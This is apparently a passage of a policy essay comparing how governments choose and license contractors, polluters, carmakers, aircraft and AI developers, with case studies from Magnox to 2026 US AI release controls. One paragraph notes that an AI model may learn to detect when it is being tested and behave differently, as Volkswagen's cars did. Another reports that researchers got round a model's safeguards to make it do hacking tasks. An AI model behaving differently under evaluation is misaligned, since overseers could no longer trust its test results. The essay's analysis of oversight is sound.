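The other three bids ranged from £4.1 to £4.4 billion. If CFP had included the work it overlooked, its estimate would have been about £4.1 billion, matching the lowest of these. Most of the increase would therefore have happened whoever won.

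The changes left the contract so different from the one firms had competed for that the NDA risked another legal challenge. In March 2017 the government announced that the contract would end nine years early.

CFP, the wrongly chosen winner, did a reasonable job. The National Audit Office's *Progress report* (2020) found that it completed 93% of the work in its renegotiated contract, worth £2.72 billion. It sealed up the first Magnox station for long-term storage and removed nearly all the fuel from the last one, which the nuclear regulator called significant achievements. It did less well on the final condition of the sites, fully meeting 45 of 97 targets and partly meeting another 25. The NDA paid it £143 million of a possible £152 million. That maximum included about £20 million for leaving early without further legal trouble.

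The NDA then took over the sites itself. By July 2019 it estimated that making them all safe for long-term storage would cost between £6.9 billion and £8.7 billion. Even if it had marked the bids perfectly, the NDA knew too little about its own sites to judge which bidder had the most realistic plan.

### Boeing, SpaceX and the value of a second winner

After the last space shuttle flight in 2011, the United States relied on Russian Soyuz capsules to take astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA paid several companies to develop replacements. In 2014 it chose among Boeing, SpaceX and Sierra Nevada for contracts to finish, test and fly their spacecraft. Price counted for about as much as the quality of the proposal and past performance combined.

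| Company | Price NASA compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | $3.01 billion | Won, as the strongest proposal |
| Sierra Nevada | $2.55 billion | Lost |
| SpaceX | $1.75 billion | Won, largely on price |

NASA judged Boeing best on technical approach, management and past performance. It signed contracts worth up to $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX, each including up to six regular flights.

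Sierra Nevada complained to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts. The company argued that NASA had given too much weight to having a system ready by the end of 2017, which the rules described only as a goal. It also argued that NASA had not looked hard enough at whether SpaceX's low price was realistic. The office rejected the complaint in January 2015.

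Neither winner was ready by 2017. SpaceX flew an empty capsule to the station in March 2019. The same capsule exploded in a ground test the next month, but no one was hurt. SpaceX carried its first two astronauts in May 2020, and by February 2026 it had launched twelve regular crews for NASA.

Boeing's first test flight, in December 2019, never reached the station because an error in the capsule's clock made it burn too much fuel. While the capsule was in orbit, engineers found a second software error that could have made two parts of the spacecraft collide after separating. Boeing repeated the flight at its own expense in 2022 and launched two astronauts in June 2024. On the way to the station, helium leaked and five thrusters failed. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and it landed safely, though NASA could not have known that it would. The astronauts, who had expected to be away for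 about a week, came home in a SpaceX capsule after nine months. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

NASA's officials thus gave their highest rating to the company that did much worse. The rating was not obviously wrong at the time, since Boeing had decades of experience in human spaceflight and SpaceX had never flown a person. But experience with older spacecraft, under contracts where NASA paid the costs, turned out to be a poor predictor of performance on a new spacecraft at a fixed price.

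Boeing also improved its terms after winning. In 2019 NASA's inspector general reported that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million more than its fixed prices, mainly to avoid a gap in flights that NASA could have covered more cheaply. NASA had not given SpaceX a chance to offer a solution. Several officials said that NASA agreed to the payment partly to keep Boeing in the programme. A buyer determined to keep two suppliers can lose some of the bargaining power that having two is supposed to provide.

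Some members of Congress had wanted NASA to pick one company to save money. The value of the second contract depends on which company NASA would have chosen alone. If it had picked only Boeing, whose proposal was rated highest, it would have had to keep buying Soyuz seats, at up to $86 million each, until well after 2020. SpaceX's contract also gave the two stranded astronauts another American way home. If NASA had picked only SpaceX, it would have saved most of the money it spent on Boeing and lost very little so far.

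In 2014 nobody knew which of these would happen. If each company had an independent 70% chance of producing a working capsule within six years, choosing both instead of one would have raised NASA's chance of having a capsule by then from 70% to 91%. Adding SpaceX to Boeing also lowered the average price. The inspector general estimated that a seat would cost about $90 million with Boeing and $55 million with SpaceX, a difference of $840 million over six flights with four seats each.

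The fixed-price contracts put most of the cost of failure on the company. Boeing had lost more than $2 billion on the programme by early 2025. The programme is less useful as a model for technologies that endanger the public, because the people most at risk were astronauts who had volunteered, and Boeing was rich enough to absorb its losses.

### The reactor pilot programme

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to get at least three new reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. Criticality is the point at which a nuclear chain reaction keeps itself going.

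A commercial reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the department has a separate power to authorise reactors built for research under its own control. The order extended this power to privately funded test reactors outside the national laboratories. Companies had to pay for designing, building, running and eventually dismantling their reactors. In its call for applications, the department said it would judge them on the readiness of the technology, the site, the company's finances and its plan for reaching criticality.

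In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects. Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor* lists the ten companies: Aalo Atomics, Antares Nuclear, Atomic Alchemy, Deep Fission, Last Energy, Natura Resources, Oklo (with two projects), Radiant, Terrestrial Energy and Valar Atomics. Oklo owned Atomic Alchemy, so it had three of the 11 places. The announcement gave no scores or rankings, so outsiders can't tell how close the decisions were.

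Three of the 11 projects met the deadline:

- Antares went first, on 4 June 2026, at the Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory.
- Valar followed on 18 June with a reactor in Utah. POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* reports that the site had been empty nine months earlier.
- Aalo succeeded early on Saturday 4 July, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

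A fourth company, Deployable Energy, had reached criticality a few days before the deadline under a different department programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. Oklo missed the deadline, but its isotope reactor in Texas had reached criticality by 6 August, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). Deep Fission had just received approval for the safety design of its underground reactor.

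Choosing many projects made the target much easier to reach. If the department had picked only three of the 11 at random, the chance that all three would meet the deadline would have been 1 in 165.

Criticality is also an easier target than it sounds. All three reactors that met it did so at "zero power", producing almost no heat. A reactor run this way needs almost no cooling and builds up very little of the radioactive material that makes accidents dangerous. Valar achieved zero-power criticality in November 2025, with a test core at a Los Alamos National Laboratory facility. In May it said its goal for 4 July was to produce power, which it called a massive leap beyond zero-power criticality. In June it announced that it had met the milestone in the president's order and was starting to raise the power.

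### Was the safety review good enough?

Supporters say the programme restored a missing step in reactor development, the small test reactor. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that the nuclear industry has often gone straight from paper designs to full-scale commercial plants, so problems appeared when they were most expensive to fix. Test reactors let companies find those problems early. The article accepts that the programme was partly for publicity and that none of the reactors is a commercial plant.

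Critics worry about the safety review because the department judging whether the reactors were safe enough was also trying to meet a presidential deadline. Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The US Army also had an interest in the project's success because it hopes to use small reactors at its bases. Jamison (2026), in *Antares Completes Reactor Criticality Test Under DOE Pilot Program*, reports that the Army lent experts to the safety review and helped make sure Antares had fuel in time.

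The department also changed the rules during the programme. In January 2026 the broadcaster NPR reported that the department had cut more than 750 pages from its safety and security requirements for these reactors and shared the new version with the companies but not the public. One change raised the radiation dose a worker could receive before the department had to open an accident investigation. The department said it was removing unnecessary rules without making the reactors less safe.

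The companies still had to pass a review. Valar received preliminary approval of its safety analysis in February 2026 and final approval on 23 April, and then had to pass an inspection of its readiness to operate. Critics say outsiders could not easily check how demanding these steps were. A good safety record would not settle the matter soon, because even if four such reactors each ran for a year without an accident, an observer could only rule out a yearly accident risk above 53% per reactor, with 95% confidence.

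### How this compares with a commission licence

Valar took ten months from selection to criticality, and the fairest comparison is with other test reactors. Kairos Power applied to the NRC in September 2021 for permission to build one called Hermes and received it in December 2023. Abilene Christian University, working with Natura, applied in August 2022 and received its permit in September 2024. Each review took just over two years and covered only construction, so both projects needed a second licence before they could operate.

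However, the reactors differ in size. Hermes should produce 35 megawatts of heat, while Valar's reactor was due to start at 0.1 megawatts. A smaller reactor contains less radioactive material, so a shorter review is reasonable. Part of the time saved is therefore due to the reactor's smaller size rather than the choice of regulator.

The costs are harder to compare. The NRC charges applicants by the hour. Its standard rate in 2025 was $318, but from October that year it charged developers of advanced reactors $148 for most of the work. A 20,000-hour review would cost about $6.4 million at the standard rate and $3 million at the lower one. Preparing an application can cost far more. NuScale, which designed a small commercial power reactor, said it spent over $500 million getting its design through the NRC. But much of that paid for engineering and testing that a commercial reactor needs anyway.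 The pilot companies will also still need NRC licences before they can sell electricity from commercial plants.

Oklo fared differently under the two procedures. It applied to the NRC in 2020 for a licence to build and run a small reactor. The commission refused in January 2022 because Oklo had not given enough information about possible accidents and which parts of the plant were important for safety. Three and a half years later, the Department of Energy gave Oklo and its subsidiary more places than anyone else.

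This doesn't prove that either agency made a mistake. Oklo had time to improve, the projects were different, and the NRC had left it free to apply again. But the NRC asked whether Oklo had shown that its reactor would be safe, while the department also asked whether it could be running by July. A firm that can meet a deadline may not be good at showing that its reactor is safe, and a deadline gives every firm a reason to take risks, as in the contests discussed earlier.

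### The performance of the losers

The court could establish that the NDA chose the wrong bidder for the Magnox sites under its own rules, but not that RSS, which had the better bid, would have cleaned up the sites better. Those rules mostly rewarded a low target cost that the NDA would later have had to revise.

Without this comparison, we can't judge how well an official selects. If most applicants are competent, an official who picks the best one and an official who picks at random may both choose a winner who does reasonably well.

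Commercial crew is the most informative of the three cases because two companies did the same job. NASA's ratings put them in the wrong order, but this is weak evidence about ratings in general, since even worthless ratings would put two companies in the right order half the time. The losing bidder, Sierra Nevada, won a separate NASA contract in 2016 to fly cargo on an uncrewed version of its spaceplane, which had not flown by the end of 2025. The company might have moved faster with the larger crew contract, but its delays give no reason to think that NASA should have chosen it over SpaceX.

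Similarly, in the reactor programme, Deployable Energy was not among the companies chosen in August 2025, but it reached criticality before nine of the 11 chosen projects. The department's first selection evidently left out at least one company capable of meeting the target.

In all three cases, promises about time or cost were unreliable. CFP's estimate grew by more than half, both space companies were years late, and eight of the 11 reactor projects missed the date they had applied to meet. Officials who score such promises may be rewarding optimism. They could test this by drawing lots between bidders with nearly equal scores and keeping the scores. After enough contracts, they could see whether winners who promised more delivered more.

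## How well do licensing regimes screen, and how are they gamed?

A licensing regulator can ask applicants for test results instead of promises. But applicants usually pay for the tests and often choose the tester, so the results may be no more reliable than a promise. Checking them requires repeating the tests independently, as a group of economists did for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

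### Who pays the auditor?

Gujarat requires many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

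*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
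| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

Engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. If an auditor invented ten readings, the chance that a college would check at least one was 89%.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About 56% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limits, compared with 85% of the readings the auditors reported. If auditors rarely reported a violation that didn't exist, they were hiding about two thirds of the real ones. They also tended to make false readings inconspicuous by putting them just below the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings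 were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. By the same calculation, auditors now hid about one violation in seven. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often for plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

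The plants responded to the more accurate tests by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

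Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its trend, which suggests the bonus mattered, although this comparison wasn't randomised. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, a better-paid auditor could keep the money and still sell a favourable report. If checks were added but auditors still depended on the plant for next year's work, they would still want a reputation for leniency.

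The highest and lowest rates of pay differed by only 17,500 rupees, or $350, per audit. That was apparently enough for a textile factory, but a company whose licence is worth billions could easily offer an auditor more. Random assignment and repeat measurements would still help, but the auditor would need much more to lose.

### Cars prepared for the test

Even an honest tester can produce a misleading result if the applicant knows exactly what the test will be. In Europe, carmakers had to publish fuel consumption figures from a standard laboratory test, in which a driver runs the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. Before 2007 no European policy depended directly on the result. Then the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each maker's new cars, which it calculates from their fuel consumption, and several countries tied car taxes to the same figures.

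Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared laboratory figures for fuel consumption with the fuel drivers bought, using a Dutch fuel card company's records for 266,000 drivers, mostly of company cars. Consumption on the road was about 12% above the official figure for the oldest models and almost 55% above it for models released in 2014. They conclude that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

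Carmakers had many ways to improve a test result. The rules didn't expressly forbid modifying the test car, so they removed mirrors and optional equipment, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the exact speeds in the test. The laboratories were independent companies, but the carmakers paid them.

Drivers of company cars may not be typical, and drivers may have become more wasteful over the years. But the gap still grew by 34 to 46 percentage points when Reynaert and Sallee controlled for various combinations of car model, distance driven, season and car age. It grew for all ten of the largest carmakers in the data. The test had existed for about a decade before the policy made passing it valuable, and the gap had been fairly stable during that time.

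The gap between laboratory and road fuel use varied about as much from car to car in later years as in earlier ones, which matters for the choice between ranking and licensing. Suppose three cars really use 5, 6 and 7 litres per 100 kilometres, 50% more than their official figures of 3.3, 4.0 and 4.7. A limit of 5 litres would let all three pass instead of one, but a ranking would still put them in the right order. The ranking might not stay accurate for long if only the winner got a prize, because the firm most willing to cheat would gain the most.

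Reynaert and Sallee estimate that car buyers gained on balance, even when the false ratings fooled them, because real compliance would have made cars more expensive or less attractive. The extra carbon dioxide harmed people who weren't party to the sale.

In 2017 the EU began replacing the test with a longer, more realistic one. It also required new cars to record their fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol cars registered in 2021 used about 24% more fuel than their ratings and diesels about 18% more, so the better test narrowed the gap but did not close it. Plug-in hybrids, which drivers charged less often than assumed in the test, emitted about three and a half times as much as their ratings.

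### Volkswagen's software

Taping over a seam exploited loose rules, but Volkswagen broke the rules outright. It used software that detected an emissions test from clues such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. During the test, the software turned on the full controls for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. On the road, it weakened those controls, and nitrogen oxide emissions reached up to 40 times the US limit.

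US regulators certified Volkswagen's diesel cars every year from the 2009 model onwards. The fraud came to light because a clean-transport research group hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit.

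Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a supposed fix. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after US and Californian regulators made clear they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Licensing failed to detect the fraud for six years, but Volkswagen confessed within months of regulators using their power to refuse the next licence.

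A defeat device works because the product detects when it is being tested. Carmakers had to program this ability, but an AI model may acquire it in training. In a 2024 test, Anthropic asked its Claude 3 Opus model to find a sentence about pizza toppings in a set of unrelated documents. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there to see whether it was paying attention. An AI regulator could therefore face a model that behaves differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if the developer did not intend to cheat.

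### When the applicant's staff do the checking

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, goes further than Gujarat's old system by authorising some of a manufacturer's own employees to check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, according to the inspector general of the Department of Transportation. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017.

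The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the tail in a single activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Boeing wanted to avoid expensive pilot training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed time in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA's training requirements group about what MCAS could do.

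A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a plane in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew of the result, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with this authority, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

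In this case the people doing the checking had the crucial result, which an outside inspector might have lacked, but they worked for the company that would suffer from disclosing it. The FAA delegates checks to manufacturers' engineers because they know the design best and because the agency has too few engineers of its own. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it, giving the FAA more say over which of a manufacturer's employees could act for it and forbidding managers to interfere with them.

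The regulator's second mistake, unrelated to delegation, was to let the planes keep flying after the first crash. FAA analysts estimated after that crash that the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA warned pilots while Boeing worked on the software, but it grounded the planes only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. It kept them on the ground for 20 months.

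### Permission to release an AI model

The US has never had a law requiring permission to build or release an AI model, but in 2026 the government began to control some releases.

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a process to review such models. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, explains that three agencies had to devise a classified test of hacking ability and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Lawfare. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early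 Government Access* (2026) describes how, after the government's review, the model would go first to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government had chosen together.

The executive order on AI expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes.

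On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

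The department used export controls, which normally govern sales of sensitive goods and software abroad. It acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official said the controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

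Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. The company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use, coordinate with the government on future models, and offer Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms in private.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had meanwhile been preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June it limited the release to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

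### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare in October, called the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had already made the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step creates a licence, but together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Other companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, so they can't treat a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June, before the administration had approved GPT-5.6.

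Conner's description fits in that companies have so much to lose from a sudden shutdown that most will probably ask permission first, whatever the order says. The strongest objection is that no law requires a developer to submit a model, and a company willing to go to court might win. Two interventions in one month are also weak evidence of a permanent system.

In another respect the system falls short of licensing, because developers have no known standard to meet. The administration completed its framework in early August but refused to publish it. In October Conner still couldn't determine which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether participating developers could share their models with foreign governments. Without a known standard, nobody outside government can tell whether the administration was right to stop Fable 5 or to approve GPT-5.6.

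One advantage of keeping a test secret is that it is harder to game. European carmakers could tune their engines to the test because they knew it down to the second, but an AI developer can't train a model to pass questions it has never seen. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a compromise based on existing export rules. For decades the government has published the thresholds that bring a product under control, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An AI regulator could likewise publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review and keep the test secret.

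Discretion can also let a developer win approval it doesn't deserve by cultivating good relations with the White House. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the company was fighting this in court when the Commerce Department acted. This doesn't show that the shutdown was a punishment, and Conner accepts that it may have been legitimate. But a company on better terms with the administration couldn't know whether a similar flaw would get it the same treatment. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, which otherwise supports the order, also warns that the review could come to favour established firms.

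The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to publish its criteria, make a written finding of broad and continuing harm before suspending a model, and inform Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The Council also points out that companies may stop sharing test results if sharing them can lead to a shutdown, so it would not let the threshold for review depend on what they volunteer.

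### Disclosure without permission

California, New York and Illinois regulate the same developers without making them ask permission.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.
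- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will add annual independent audits from 2028.

Under these laws, the states don't decide whether a model may go on sale, so they can't wrongly reject a safe model or stop a dangerous one in advance. The laws work by exposing developers to publicity, fines and lawsuits. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, so the fine alone is unlikely to change developers' behavior much.

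The Illinois audits could be more demanding, but Gujarat also had annual independent audits. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do, the auditors will have a reason to please them, as they did in Gujarat. Illinois could reduce this problem cheaply by assigning auditors itself and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

In October 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which states that each company should have four layers of controls and audits. Nothing in it is legally binding, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline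 Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports federal testing and annual independent audits. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair.

### A proposal modelled on aircraft certification

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out what a full system of permission for frontier AI might look like. Salvador calls it approval regulation, meaning that a firm can't sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. The proposal follows the FAA's process for certifying aircraft designs:

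1. A developer planning to use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model must first get permission. It describes the model, estimates how capable it will become at each stage, and agrees to safety and security measures.
2. While the regulator monitors the training, it lists the requirements that the finished model must meet. The developer proposes an experiment for each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
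4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may release it and what precautions must continue afterwards.

The regulator steps in before training because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. Someone could steal it, or the company could secretly use it internally.

Salvador identifies five main difficulties. The first is evasion, particularly when a developer secretly uses an unapproved model inside the company. This is harder to detect than an airline flying an uncertified plane, because the developer can run the model in its own data centre. Salvador proposes better tracking of computing power and protection for whistleblowers.

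The second is writing a complete list of requirements, and the third is finding experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. These two seem the most serious. Aircraft engineers know how much load a wing must bear and how to test it, and the FAA still missed the flaws in MCAS. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, and a developer that proposes its own experiments has a reason to choose ones it expects to pass.

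Fourth, computing power may be a poor guide to danger. Salvador notes that improvements in algorithms have been making models more capable for the same amount of computing. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, a model as capable as one just above the threshold today would need only about a ninth of the threshold in two years, and would escape review. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but it would then have to examine more and more harmless models.

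The last difficulty is the burden on developers. Delay hurts developers more in AI than in most industries because models go out of date quickly. If a model leads the field for six months, a 30-day review takes a sixth of that time. A two-year review of a reactor that will run for forty years is equivalent to only a twentieth of its operating life.

Salvador recommends starting work on better tests, clearer requirements and ways to track computing power long before any approval system begins. This is sensible, because a regulator without them would have to approve almost everything or almost nothing.

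Salvador supports the proposal with the FAA's safety record, counting only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in 737 MAX crashes, because foreign airlines operated the planes. In January 2025, a mid-air collision over Washington killed 67 people, though that was mainly a failure of air traffic management rather than certification. Flying is still very safe, but it became so over decades as investigators learned from crashes, and a regulator can't plan to learn from catastrophic AI accidents in the same way.

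### Checking the company instead

Some of these problems would be easier to handle if the regulator examined the developer as well as its models. In arguing for regulating companies, Ball and Ramakrishnan said that no test of a model will reveal poor security or a badly vetted employee. The car and aircraft cases strengthen their argument. Testing more Volkswagens in the laboratory wouldn't have exposed the software, but examining the company's engineering records might have. Boeing already had the damning simulator result in its files.

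Reviewing the company also avoids the problem of the computing threshold, and the regulator doesn't have to start again with every release. If a developer released six models a year and each needed a 30-day review, it would have a model under review for about half the year.

However, a company's general reputation can be a poor guide to its next product. Boeing would surely have passed a competence review in 2012, when the 737 MAX project was starting, and in 2014 NASA rated it above SpaceX. A company-wide licence is also hard to revoke. Grounding the 737 MAX alone was costly, and withdrawing Boeing's right to make any planes would have disrupted airlines worldwide.

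Inspecting a company also can't establish what a particular model can do, so an AI regulator would probably need to review both companies and models, much as the FAA certifies aircraft designs and factories separately.

### Which mistakes come to light?

| Case | Mistaken approvals | Refusals and delays | How the problem came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Auditors hid about two thirds of violations | Not measured | Researchers repeated the tests |
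| European fuel ratings | False figures from all major makers | Not measured | Researchers obtained fuel records |
| Volkswagen diesels | About 11 million cars | None known | Engineers tested cars on the road |
| Boeing 737 MAX | One design, 346 deaths | 20 months on the ground, after the crashes | Two planes crashed |
| US frontier AI, June 2026 | Unknown | Fable 5 off for 19 days, GPT-5.6 restricted for 12 | The companies announced it |

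The table can't show how often licensing fails overall, because people study the licensing systems that have failed. It does show that a regulator may approve unfit products for years without noticing. The harm itself revealed the failure only in the case of the 737 MAX, because a crash has an obvious cause and identifiable victims. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from Volkswagen's US cars would cause about 59 early deaths, but nobody can identify the victims. A licensing system can therefore have a clean record because it works well or because its failures are hard to trace. Unannounced repeat tests are the best way to tell the difference.

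False rejections are usually even harder to see. If a regulator refuses a good product, nobody finds out what the product would have done. Firms that don't apply because the process is too expensive leave no record. This gives regulators a reason to be too cautious, since officials get the blame for a disaster but rarely for an invention that never appeared. The history of US drug law fits this pattern. Salvador recounts that Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, after a medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people, and tightened the law in 1962 after thalidomide caused birth defects.

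Delay can become just as visible when the people it harms can organise. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters because promising drugs were taking too long to reach dying patients, and the agency later created faster routes to approval.

Fable 5 was unusual because it was already on sale. Its users knew what they had lost, and security experts could compare it with rival models and object within days. A regulator that stopped a model before release would hear from the developer but not from the people who would have used the model, so the regulator's mistakes would attract much less attention.

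For AI models, the government can partly check whether a refusal was a mistake, because rivals often reach the same level of ability within months. If a similar model then goes on sale and does no unusual harm, the refusal may have been a mistake. But the delay may also have prevented harm by giving trusted partners time to repair the software that the model could have attacked. To tell which explanation is right, the government would have to record which flaws the partners found and fixed while only they had access to the model.

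## How many developers should be admitted, and when should there be none?

Whoever chooses the developers also decides how many there will be, either directly or through the strictness of a licensing standard. The right number, which is sometimes zero, depends on how each extra developer affects its rivals and everyone else.

### Being paid not to sell

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies a seller with a single object that every buyer would hate a rival to have. Its main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that another country might get them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 it got $350 million in US economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling its nuclear weapons.

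Suppose two firms each value a licence at 10, and each would lose 30 if the other had it. In an ordinary auction, both bid up to 40, because winning brings in 10 and avoids the loss of 30. The seller gets 40 for a licence worth 10 to its owner.

The seller can earn even more by selling to nobody. It asks each firm for 30 and announces that if either refuses to pay, the other will get the licence. A firm that refused would lose 30 anyway, so both pay. (Strictly, the seller has to ask for slightly less than 30.)

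| | Seller receives | Each firm ends up with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 40 | -30 | -20 |
| Both firms pay for no sale | 60 | -30 | 0 |
| Nobody ever offers the licence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jehiel and colleagues prove that, to earn the most, a seller who knows what each buyer stands to gain and lose should sell only if some buyer values the object at more than the other buyers together would lose if that buyer got it.

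In this example, not selling is also best for the seller and the two firms combined, because a sale would reduce their total payoff by 20. But the 60 is only a transfer from the firms to the seller, and the firms would be better off if the licence had never existed.

The calculation also leaves out everyone who isn't bidding. If each firm valued the licence at 50, the seller would earn 80 by selling it, and the seller and the firms would together gain 20. But if the project's expected harm to the public were 100, society would lose 80 overall. Ignoring the public can also stop a worthwhile project. With the original numbers, public benefits of 50 would make the project worth 30 overall, but a seller who cared only about revenue would still take the 60 and block it.

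### Threats, pacts and hidden harm

The no-sale result assumes that the seller can commit to its threats, that firms can't escape the harm by staying away, and that they can't pay each other to hold out. A government that cared about the total wouldn't carry out its threat to sell, since the sale would destroy 20, and firms that knew this could safely refuse to pay. The seller also has to keep its promise not to sell, even though after collecting 60 it could hold an auction and collect another 40. Ukraine made its promise believable by starting to destroy its weapons, but a government that refuses a licence can still grant it later.

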